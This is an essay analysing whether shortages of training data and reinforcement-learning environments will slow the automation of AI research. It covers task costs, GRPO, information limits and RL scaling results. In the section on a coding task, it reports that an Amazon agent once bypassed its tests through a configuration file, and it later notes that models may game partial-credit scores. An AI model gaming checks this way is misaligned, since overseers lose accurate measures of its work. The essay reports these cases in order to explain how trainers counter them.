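# Will data and training-environment bottlenecks make the automation of AI research gradual?

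## What is the dispute about?

AI companies already use AI systems to write much of the code, and run some of the experiments, behind their next models. If AI systems come to do most of this research, progress could speed up, because each better model would also be better at research. Whether it does depends partly on data. Current models learn new skills from enormous numbers of examples and practice problems, many of them written by human experts, and people who study AI progress disagree about how much that dependence matters. One camp expects AI that can match human researchers across many fields to arrive gradually, with each improvement harder to get than the last. The other expects a steep rise soon after AI takes over most AI research, because AI systems would then write their own practice problems and find ways to learn from fewer of them.

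### How companies train a frontier model

A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) first learns from text, in a stage called pretraining. The developer feeds a neural network part of a passage, has it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and compares the prediction with the real continuation. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens, and the largest models now learn from tens of trillions, according to Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*. The article also cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that all the accessible text of decent quality comes to about 300 trillion tokens, a large supply but one that companies can foresee using up.

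Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining. Leading companies publish little about their methods, but *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete recipe from Amazon for a mid-sized model. The model first learned to imitate about nine million worked examples. It then went through seven rounds of reinforcement learning, in which it made its own attempts and a scoring procedure rewarded the good ones. The rounds covered reasoning, competitive programming, following instructions, using tools, software work, web search and the general quality of answers. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, even credits post-training with the entire improvement between releases that share a base model, such as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

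In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the start-ups that supply them, describe a task as an instruction plus a grader, which is the test, program or second model that scores the attempt. The model works on the task inside an environment, such as a code repository or a copy of a travel-booking website. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

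### One coding task, from instruction to weights

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's training system turns a bug that users reported in a public code repository into a task. The task contains the bug report, the repository as it was before the fix, a software image that recreates the conditions the code needs to run, and a set of tests. Before training, the system checks that the tests pass with the known fix and fail without it. Two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of such bugs, failed this check because their tests passed without any fix.

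Suppose the trainer now starts sixteen rollouts, or attempts, each in its own sealed-off computer. In each one, the model reads the report and then may issue tens or hundreds of commands, reading the output of each before issuing the next. The model picks its words partly at random, so the attempts diverge. When an attempt ends, the trainer extracts the changes to the code, applies them to a clean copy on a second machine and runs the tests there. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, uses the same all-or-nothing score.

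The tests have to be robust. An earlier Amazon agent used a test-configuration file to bypass them. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the work the score was meant to reward. Yan and colleagues' trainer now excludes such files from the changes it grades.

The scores then have to change the weights. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made widely known. It compares attempts at the same task with one another. In its simplest version, the one that Chang and colleagues used for web search, each rollout gets an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the group's average:

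$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

If four of the sixteen rollouts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The usual version also divides by the spread of the rewards. The update makes the tokens in successful rollouts slightly more probable and those in failed rollouts slightly less probable. Each rollout gets a single reward, with no labels for which commands helped or where a failed attempt went wrong, so only repetition over many tasks separates useful habits from coincidences.

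If all sixteen rollouts pass, or all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A task is therefore useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes doesn't, and a model that keeps improving uses up its tasks. Chang and colleagues discard groups with identical results. Running sixteen rollouts is also expensive for coding tasks, because each one needs a fresh machine, a long episode and a run of the test suite, whereas a maths answer takes a moment to check. Amazon's system started 3.1 million of these machines in two weeks, for 122 training runs. The task itself costs extra, and Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put its price between $200 and $2,000.

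### The argument before and after o1

The idea that practice material could hold AI back is older than this way of training. In July 2020, Richard Ngo's forum post *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* set out two hypotheses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. The "easy paths" hypothesis is that many training environments would push a learning system towards general intelligence. The "hard paths" hypothesis is that such environments are rare, and most systems get stuck with narrow skills. Ngo was unsure which was right but thought people were neglecting the second. Chess, Go and StarCraft had each looked like a test of general intelligence, but training on each had produced a system that was good at one game.

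GPT-3, which had appeared two months before Ngo's post, seemed to weaken his argument. It had trained on ordinary internet text, yet it showed a surprising range of abilities. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) noted that making the model vastly larger had not brought the diminishing returns many people expected. One commenter on Ngo's post replied that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a Go simulator, and that GPT-3 had not needed even one full pass through its text. The commenter asked whether researchers would really have so much computing power that their main problem was thinking of tasks hard enough to use it. Ngo answered that he was mostly talking about the coming decades, and that the case that environments were already a bottleneck was much weaker. He also agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

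The commenter's question sounds less rhetorical now. Barber and Denain date the change to OpenAI's o1, which learned from maths and coding problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* publicly described the method in January 2025. One of its models, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no worked examples in between. Companies have since widened the range of tasks and used far more computing power on them, and Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck. Ngo's worry was slightly different. He doubted that anyone would know which environments lead to general intelligence, while companies today have a fair idea of what they want but struggle to get enough of it at sufficient quality. But his premise that neural networks become good at exactly the things they get feedback on has carried over to the current debate.

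### The two views

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel states that premise in its bluntest recent form in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). He describes reinforcement learning as a way to produce data. The company uses computing power to generate attempts, keeps the ones that the grader approves and trains on those. This only works if the model already has some chance of succeeding, so human experts must first supply examples for each skill. Patel estimates that this takes hundreds of experts per skill. He also compares the roughly 200 million tokens of language that a person takes in by adulthood with the tens to hundreds of trillions used to train a frontier model. Even ten trillion would be 50,000 times what the person takes in.

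The gradual view builds on this. If models need so much data per skill, and each skill helps only a little with the next, capability grows about as fast as people can produce good tasks. Easy tasks stop being useful for training, and their replacements need scarcer experts and longer episodes. The same applies to AI research, which consists of many skills. Some of them, such as judging which experiment is worth running, are barely recorded in any dataset. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, made this last point to the news site Transformer for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. On this view, AI becomes useful in one part of research after another, and research never speeds up everywhere at once. Patel himself does not draw that conclusion. He leaves open whether AI systems that need this much data could solve the research problems that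 still keep them from learning as humans do.

The steep view expects them to do just that. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, makes the strongest case for it in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He points out that better software largely means getting the same capability from less computing power and less data. So a company that automates AI research can have its AI researchers work on reducing how much data AI needs. Humans show that far more efficient learning is possible. Learning algorithms also tend to transfer well to new tasks, even though trained networks usually don't. A network that has mastered chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, used one algorithm to master both games. An algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person would need only as much data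 about each job as a person does, and Davidson thinks companies could collect that in months.

The two sides mostly agree about today's models. They disagree about whether models will keep needing so much data for long enough to slow the automation of AI research. This need could slow automation at several points.

### Three questions that people run together

Davidson divides the future into three phases. In the *scaling* phase, progress continues much as it has until AI matches humans at AI research. In the *software intelligence explosion* that follows, better algorithms and data make AI progress accelerate while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. In the *broad deployment* phase, AI learns the thousands of other jobs in the economy.

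Davidson places the border between scaling and explosion at a milestone called AI-human parity. A company reaches parity when it would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, if those researchers used no AI from after 2020. Davidson expects the acceleration to start around parity because people and AI systems have different strengths, so together they would achieve much more than either alone, perhaps ten times what the humans could. Nobody has shown that any company is at parity yet. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that the early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval points to "no". *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI already automates significant parts of AI R&D, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or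 designs its successors.

"Not enough data" can also mean several things. Davidson credits Herbie Bradley with a split into three:

- **Quantity** is more data of a kind the company already has, such as further coding tasks at the same difficulty.
- **Quality** is data that teaches the same skills to a higher standard, such as harder coding tasks or an expert's step-by-step solutions.
- **Coverage** is data on skills that are missing altogether. A company might own thousands of finished spreadsheets and not one recording of an analyst building one.

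More training data of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. For example, a million extra bug fixes would not show a model how a good researcher drops a failing project.

*Do data shortages delay the automation of AI research?* The two sides are closer on this question than they may appear. Davidson thinks a significant delay is plausible, mainly because code is abundant but demonstrations of research judgement are not. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, he thinks companies may have to build data for most parts of the research workflow. The steep view therefore predicts that the recent trend will roughly continue until parity, possibly for a long time, whereas the gradual view predicts that progress will slow before then as tasks become harder to make and models learn less from them. Steady progress today is evidence against that slowdown, but it tells us little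 about what happens after parity.

*Do they stop progress from accelerating afterwards?* The disagreement is sharpest here. Davidson grants that the explosion would run into data problems, because quality is harder to raise once no human expert can demonstrate anything better, and coverage gets worse when AI invents techniques that no human has written about. But he argues that these problems would slow every step by about the same proportion. If successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. He would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. His argument depends on the proportion staying constant. If the slowdown factor doubled with each step, from 1 to 2 to 4, the same three advances would take 12 months each and progress would not accelerate. People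 who hold the gradual view expect something like this, so they predict no sharp acceleration just after parity. Judging which is likelier requires models of how research effort turns into progress, as well as evidence about data.

*Do they delay other fields?* An AI system could be excellent at AI research and know very little about running a chip factory. Davidson expects a short lag, with AI learning to do most of the work in competitive industries within about a year of the explosion. The sceptics whom Transformer describes expect a long one. They say current models don't understand messy workplaces well enough to simulate them, and won't until they have data from those workplaces. They cite self-driving cars, which can practise on real roads only as fast as safety allows. On this view, AI would improve slowly in other fields for years, whatever happens inside the AI companies.

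The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. Someone could consistently expect a late start, a rapid explosion inside the AI companies and then a slow spread through the rest of the economy. That person would agree with each camp about something.

The word "gradual" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean *slow*, so that the whole process takes many years. Reed's suggestion that small frictions could stretch a takeoff by several years is a claim of this kind, and it is compatible with acceleration throughout. It can mean *steady*, with about the same gain every year, which may still be fast. Or it can mean *decelerating*, with each year bringing less than the year before, which is what "diminishing returns" implies if spending and effort don't grow to compensate. In the invented example above, advances that take 18, 9 and 4.5 months are slower than advances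 that take 12, 6 and 3, but they still accelerate. Even a well-documented delay of some years would therefore support only the claim that progress is slow. Showing that it is decelerating requires the rate of progress at two different times, on a measure that has not changed in between.

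## What does a training task cost, and is the cost rising?

On the gradual view, useful tasks should get more expensive as models improve. Public evidence on this is limited. AI companies rarely disclose what they pay, and many of the people who discuss prices sell tasks themselves.

### Prices in early 2026

The best figures come from Barber and Denain's interviews. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, but a founder of one environment start-up called $20,000 rare but possible for especially complex software engineering tasks.

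The environment can add a lot to the cost of a task. SemiAnalysis, an AI and chip industry research firm, put a copy of a website at about $20,000. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service. But one copy can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, the expensive copy adds $1,000 to each and the cheap one adds about $67. The cheap one may still be a bad buy. A researcher at one lab complained that most people use AI to throw together a buggy website that is useless for training. Coding environments more often hold a single task each, because setting up a code repository costs relatively little.

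Two founders independently said that labs also pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights to a product, so a $500 task would cost $2,000 to $2,500. According to ChinaTalk, American labs want to keep their training recipes confidential and stop rivals from training on the same material. Selling an existing environment to another customer costs the vendor almost nothing, so the price one lab pays may be well below what the task cost to make, and a high price may reflect secrecy more than difficulty.

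Contracts often cost six or seven figures a quarter. A researcher at one of the newer labs had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, which would buy 300 to 500 tasks at $1,000 each.

### Are experts scarce, or is checking their work the hard part?

Assuming an expert charges $100 an hour, $200 pays for two hours of work and $2,000 pays for twenty. Someone has to write the instruction, build the grader and then look for ways to cheat it, which one founder said takes many rounds. A second expert may have to solve the task without seeing the answer, to show that it is possible. The vendor also has to check that the task is neither too easy nor too hard for the model that will train on it, and tasks that fail any of these checks still cost money to make.

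Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly saw the bottleneck in supervision and quality control. One founder said that finding experts isn't that hard, but that managing them and controlling quality is. A lab researcher said it was hard to keep contractors motivated and to make sure they didn't have a language model do the work. Another founder said that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality kept the company from earning more. Large data companies such as Mercor and Surge charge partly for supervision and partly for staffing projects faster than a lab could hire.

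Peter McIntyre puts more weight on the shortage of human expertise, which he told Transformer heavily limits the work of building environments. He runs Trajectory Labs, which builds them for several frontier AI companies. The company makes tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Writing these tasks takes skilled red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and the supply of top red-teamers is limited. McIntyre also raised the quality-control problem, warning that companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop".

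Both accounts can be right, because qualified people are scarcer in some fields than in others. Many people can check an expense report, but very few can tell whether a new kind of attack is any good. If management is the constraint, a vendor can use extra money to improve its procedures and expand quickly, but if the constraint is a small number of specialists, extra money mostly raises their pay until more people learn the skill.

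AI research is probably one of the scarce fields. Barber and Denain name it as an area where labs have the expertise to build tasks themselves. A task built in-house has no vendor price, but designing its graders takes time that researchers could otherwise spend on research.

Some kinds of work are hard to grade even with the right expert. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* describes the reasoning of Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months to sell specialised datasets. Most work depends heavily on its context. A recording of an expert doing a job well doesn't show whether a different approach would have turned out better or worse, but a grader has to score those different approaches. Ho expects labs to need more than $100 billion of targeted data collection in the coming years. He would be selling some of that data, but his point about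 grading doesn't depend on the forecast.

### Why task prices might follow compute

Mechanize, a start-up that builds tasks and environments, makes the most explicit argument for rising prices. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) start with the cost of training on a task a company already owns. An attempt at a task from SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software bugs described earlier, took about 20,000 tokens on average. In their experience, attempts at the newest training tasks already took about 100,000. They projected that this would reach 500,000 within a year, based on Epoch AI's observation that the length of attempts was growing about fivefold a year.

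They priced those tokens at $15 per million, which xAI charged customers for the output of its Grok 4 model. They also assumed 64 rollouts per task, a number they took from DeepSeek-R1. One training run would then cost

$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

per task. Companies reuse tasks across experiments and final training runs. With five uses, the compute spent on one task comes to $2,400. The same calculation with 100,000 tokens gives $480 over five uses, which fits their claim that spending much less than about $500 on a task was already inefficient in August 2025.

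Erdil and colleagues treat tasks and compute as complements, which means each is worth more when a company has more of the other. A company that spends $2,400 of compute on a $100 task saves a little on the task but may waste the compute, because a model learns little from a poor task. Erdil and colleagues therefore expect spending per task to rise in proportion to the compute used on each task.

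A simple model, which is not in their essay, shows when this would follow. Suppose a company with a fixed budget pays a price $p$ for each task and then spends $c$ on compute to train on it. The number of tasks it can afford is proportional to $1/(p+c)$. Suppose also that the model learns an amount proportional to $p^a$ from each task, where $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly quality rises with price. The company learns the most in total when it pays

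$$p^* = \frac{a}{1-a}\,c$$

If quality rises with the square root of price, $a$ is 0.5 and the company should spend $2,400 on the task, the same as it spends on compute. If $a$ is 0.2, it should spend $600. In both cases the best price doubles when compute per task doubles, as Erdil and colleagues predict. But their argument does not include an estimate of how much quality an extra dollar buys, and the best price depends on that.

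The $2,400 estimate is also uncertain. It falls to $600 with 16 rollouts instead of 64. The $15 is a retail price, which Erdil and colleagues justify because a company could sell the same computing power to customers. That is reasonable for a company with more demand than it can serve, which is how Anthropic describes itself in its IPO filing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. But the same article estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that margin, tokens with a retail price of $2,400 would cost about $360 to produce, so a lab that considers only what it actually spends would have much less reason to pay thousands of dollars for a task.

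Mechanize would benefit if labs accepted the argument. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025), which the same three people published a month earlier, argued that cheap contract labour could no longer teach models anything important and that full-time specialists would have to spend months building tasks. Both essays end with a job advertisement. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the 100,000-token figure is based on the company's own experience.

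### Did the price prediction come true?

Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, labs would favour quality over quantity and would probably soon be paying a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. Barber and Denain conducted their interviews roughly halfway through that year. Most tasks then cost less than $2,000, and some cost $200, well below what Mechanize had already called wasteful. Labs were evidently still buying cheap tasks, although the most expensive ordinary tasks cost close to the predicted amount.

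No per-task price from after August 2026 seems to be public, so the prediction remains unsettled. The reports on the market from November 2026 give total spending and contract terms, but not the cost of a typical task.

The interviews don't show a trend either, since they give prices at about one date. A trend would also be hard to interpret without knowing which tasks the labs were buying. ChinaTalk points out that an environment loses value as models improve. After a while a developer could get good slide decks, or even an environment for practising slide-making, from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, instead of paying a vendor. So the price of any particular task probably falls over time, while the average price can rise because labs move on to more demanding tasks. The gradual view depends on a rise in the price of tasks that are still useful for training the best current model.

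Some indirect evidence suggests that the cost per task is rising. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected demand to move towards long tasks that cross several applications. Such tasks have more steps to simulate and more ways to succeed, so each should take more hours of expert work. Wing VC, a venture capital firm that writes about this market as an investor, argues in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) that checking the work gets harder as models improve, so vendors have to keep renewing their environments. Prices at the frontier are therefore likely to be rising, but nobody has measured how fast.

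### What a billion dollars buys

In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. How many tasks this would buy depends on the price of each. The last column of the table below applies Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in compute to every task. The table excludes the separate cost of environments.

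| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Compute to train on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 million | $12 billion |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | $120 million |

The last figure is surely too low, because a $20,000 task would normally involve much longer attempts. The first figure shows why a lab might turn down five million cheap tasks. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which cites The Information. Training on all the cheap tasks would have cost about three times that much.

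It is unclear whether Anthropic spent the billion. Wing VC estimated in January 2026 that the company was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, and that the labs' spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $90 million would reach only $450 million. The billion may have been meant to cover more kinds of environment, or Anthropic may have scaled back the plan.

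Broader spending totals combine training tasks with other data, so they don't show what a task costs or whether that cost is rising. Transformer puts AI companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, citing Forbes, reports that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms and that no separate estimate exists for reinforcement learning environments.

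A billion dollars is becoming a small sum compared with spending on compute. It was about a quarter of Anthropic's training spending in 2025. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute on training, research and internal use of its models in the first half of 2026, up from $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025. A full year at the 2026 rate would cost nearly $12 billion, and $1 billion is about 8% of that.

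OpenAI's budget shows a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and another $1 billion on research compute in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* reports that it expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and perhaps $19 billion in 2026. Barber and Denain use the $19 billion for comparison, and a billion dollars of tasks would be about 5% of it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) also gives a figure of $19 billion, but that figure covers all of OpenAI's research and development in 2025.

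However, payments to vendors are only part of what data costs. Transformer cites guesses that about 20% of the companies' compute goes to generating data. For Anthropic, 20% of $12 billion would be $2.4 billion, well above the sum it discussed spending on environments. The time its own staff spend on tasks is an additional cost.

### Do dearer tasks mean diminishing returns?

Diminishing returns would mean that each further dollar buys less improvement than the last. The price of a task is only half of that calculation:

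$$\text{gain per dollar} = \frac{\text{gain per task}}{\text{price per task}}$$

If tasks become five times as expensive and each teaches the model ten times as much, a dollar buys twice the improvement it did before. This is plausible, because a task that requires a model to plan, build and debug a large system may teach it things that no number of small bug fixes would. But an equally expensive task could teach less, if vendors have to work harder just to find something the model can't already do.

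Mechanize attributes rising prices to tasks becoming more valuable, as labs put more compute behind each one and want it to be good. On the gradual view, prices rise because useful tasks become harder to produce. The number of tasks sold would help distinguish these explanations, since stronger demand should raise both prices and sales volume, while shrinking supply should raise prices and hold volume down.

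The evidence suggests strong demand. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a product head at the data company Scale AI says that over half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. But these are shares of one company's work and don't include a count of tasks. Rapidly growing demand could also hide a real supply problem.

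Tasks are also a modest part of the total bill. If a lab spends $12 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on tasks, a doubling in the price of tasks would add $1 billion, or about 8%, to the combined cost of the same purchases. A tenfold increase would add $9 billion, or about 70%, which would strain the budget. Moderate price rises therefore can't do much to slow a lab with this budget, as long as it can buy enough good tasks. A shortage of people who can make them could slow it even if it were willing to pay almost any price.

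Growing budgets make the effect of rising prices harder to see. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's compute for research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year. If its task budget grew as fast, Anthropic could buy as many tasks as before even if the price of each rose fivefold. Each dollar might then be buying less while the models improved at the same pace, which would mean diminishing returns without deceleration.

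Growing budgets can make up for rising task prices only while the money keeps growing. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, a pace no company can keep up for long. OpenAI forecasts $665 billion of spending on training and running its models through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. If such plans hold, budgets could keep making up for rising prices for years. If investors or customers won't provide the money, a fall in gain per dollar would show up as slower progress.

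To find out whether returns are diminishing, a lab would have to measure capability gained per dollar spent on tasks. It could spend $10 million on tasks chosen for last year's model, train that model on them with a fixed amount of compute, and record the improvement on a test that the vendors had never seen. It could then do the same with this year's model and $10 million of this year's tasks. The $10 million would have to include staff time and the compute used to make tasks, as well as vendors' prices. The lab would also have to interpret the scores carefully, because going from 85% to 95% may be a bigger achievement than going from 30% to 40%. To be relevant to the automation of AI research, the test would have to cover skills like choosing experiments, since the same spending could produce large gains in bug fixing but small gains in research judgement. Labs presumably run smaller comparisons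 like this when choosing vendors, but none appears to have published one that relates dollars spent on tasks to capability gained.

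## Why might useful signal become scarcer as models improve?

How much a model learns from a task depends partly on how often it succeeds. GRPO, the training method described earlier, compares rollouts of the same task, so the model learns nothing from a group in which they all pass or all fail.

### How often does a group teach nothing?

Suppose a model passes a task with probability $p$ and the trainer runs a group of $G$ independent rollouts. They all pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of getting a mixture is

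$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The table works this out for groups of 64. The last column divides 64 by the chance of a mixed group.

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Rollouts per mixed group, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 64 |
| 3% | 86% | 75 |
| 1% | 47% | 135 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 1,030 |

Getting useful signal from a task takes little compute until the pass rate falls to a few percent, and then the compute needed rises quickly. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave about the same threshold. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task that the model never solves may also be impossible.

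The formula is symmetric, so a pass rate of 99% is as bad as 1%. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) permanently removed a problem from training once the model solved it in at least 90% of its attempts. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested moving on at around 70%. At that level almost every group of 64 is still mixed, but the model has at most 30 percentage points left to gain on the task, and a harder task may offer more.

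As a model improves, some tasks that were once difficult become too easy to provide useful signal, while others it never solved come within reach. For this reason, one interviewee wanted a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. Signal becomes scarcer only if tasks become too easy faster than new ones come within reach. This could happen if vendors can't make enough hard tasks, or if there are many tasks the model has mastered and many it solves only 0.1% of the time, but few in between.

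### Why longer tasks give less signal for the same compute

A mixed group can still contain very little information. The average information in a pass-or-fail result is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail result gives the trainer at most 1 bit of information, when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 1%, it gives only 0.08 bits, because the trainer could have guessed the result almost every time.

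The score arrives only at the end of the rollout, however long that takes. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compares this with pretraining, where every token gives feedback. He estimates that feedback at up to 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 bits once the model predicts text well. A rollout of 10,000 tokens offers at most 1 bit in total, or 0.0001 bits per token. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

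Rollouts yield less information per token as tasks get longer. At a pass rate of 50%, a million tokens of rollouts would yield at most 50 bits if each attempt took 20,000 tokens, 10 bits at 100,000 tokens, and 2 bits at 500,000 tokens (the attempt lengths are Mechanize's, and the last is a projection). So even if a company always found tasks of ideal difficulty, the same amount of generated text would yield one twenty-fifth as much information.

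Dwarkesh Patel adds that low pass rates make this worse. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, showing it the correct answer provides $\log_2(1/0.01)$, or 6.6 bits. Letting it try once and telling it whether it passed provides 0.08 bits on average, about one-eightieth as much. Patel also argues from scaling laws, the observed relationships between computing power and performance, that raising a pass rate from 0.001% to 0.01% takes about as much compute as raising it from 0.01% to 0.1%. Most of the progress from almost always failing to being competent therefore happens at pass rates where reinforcement learning provides almost no information, so it has to come from pretraining or human examples.

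Both arguments set an upper limit on what a model could learn from its scores. They don't measure what it actually learns, as Ord points out, and much of the information in internet text has little value.

### Can a few bits be enough?

Reinforcement learning works much better than one would expect from these numbers. Beren Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, notes that a few hundred or a few thousand training steps can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance, and that strong gains sometimes appear within ten steps. He once accepted Ord's reasoning but now offers what he calls a speculative explanation for the discrepancy. He suggests that the few bits in a score all concern success at the task, while most of the huge number of bits from pretraining concern predicting words that have no bearing on whether the model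 can do a job.

The average of 0.08 bits also combines very different values for passes and failures. If a model passes a task 1% of the time, each pass carries 6.6 bits and each failure about 0.01. The one successful rollout identifies which of a hundred attempts to imitate, and that may be more useful than many pages of text about the subject.

But this helps only after a success has occurred. Millidge agrees with Patel that a model needs a reasonable pass rate before reinforcement learning can begin, and he thinks the method can make only small, precise changes to a model that is already close to succeeding. Companies get a model to that point through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model learns from text that resembles the desired behaviour, and they have to obtain that text first. So his explanation resolves much of the puzzle about efficiency,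 but it doesn't undermine the gradual view's main premise that each new skill first needs suitable data.

Trainers can also try to get more information from each rollout by giving **partial credit**, a finer score than pass or fail. A score with ten equally likely values would provide 3.3 bits, and a group in which every rollout fails could still be useful if some attempts got further than others. Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of such a score. A model might also learn to earn partial credit without getting closer to a solution.

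Step-by-step grading scores the work along the way. Fifty scored steps in a 500,000-token rollout could provide up to 50 bits instead of 1. That is still only 0.0001 bits per token, but the scores would also show where an attempt went wrong. However, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is good. *DeepSeek-R1* reports trying this kind of grading without much success.

A curriculum keeps pass rates in the useful range by raising task difficulty as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues' rule of dropping easy problems is a simple version, and in a direct comparison it raised the performance they projected for very long training. But a curriculum can't shorten rollouts, and it requires a supply of tasks at every level of difficulty.

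Self-distillation is meant to recover the token-by-token feedback of pretraining. After a failed attempt, the trainer gives the model extra information, such as an error message or a correct solution, and records the model's new word predictions. The trainer then trains the model to make the same predictions without the extra information. The model can learn this way even from a group of rollouts that all failed, provided that the error message is informative and the model understands it. A cruder method, training the model to imitate its own successful attempts, also gives feedback on every token, but Millidge reports that it works less well than reinforcement learning. The number of bits of feedback is therefore evidently a poor predictor of how much a model will learn, whichever side of the debate uses it.

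### Do the measured returns flatten?

Experiments that keep increasing compute are more informative than these theoretical limits. Khatri and colleagues, at Meta and several universities, ran the first large study of this kind. They took about 53,000 maths problems, held out 1,000 for testing, and trained a model with 8 billion weights on the rest. Every 100 training steps, they measured the model's pass rate on the held-out problems. The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), and the longest run used 100,000.

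Performance followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the pass rate after an amount of compute $C$, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The model has made half of its total gain when compute reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. For ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe, $B$ was about 2. With that value, the model has made 80% of its total gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times. A curve fitted to the first half of the longest run correctly predicted the second half.

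So returns clearly flatten, but only one model was tested on one set of problems, which it repeated as compute increased. ScaleRL's ceiling was a pass rate of about 61%, and other changes moved such ceilings considerably. Doing one calculation at higher numerical precision raised an earlier recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised the ceiling. A larger model beat the 8-billion-weight model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. None of these runs shows what would have happened if the researchers had kept adding new problems, as a company would.

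Two studies from 2026 used a simpler curve, in which every tenfold increase in compute raises performance by the same number of percentage points. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human chess games and then on puzzles, where the reward was 1 only if every move was correct. Most of the runs ended before performance levelled off, and the curve described them well.

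In the chess experiments, models with more pretraining started from a higher level and also improved faster under reinforcement learning. A 1-billion-weight language model trained on maths showed the same pattern. As total compute for the 20-million-weight chess model grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. This is evidence against the idea that signal necessarily gets scarcer as models improve, because the stronger models improved more with the same compute. But these were tiny models with a large supply of puzzles, and most of them still had plenty of room to improve.

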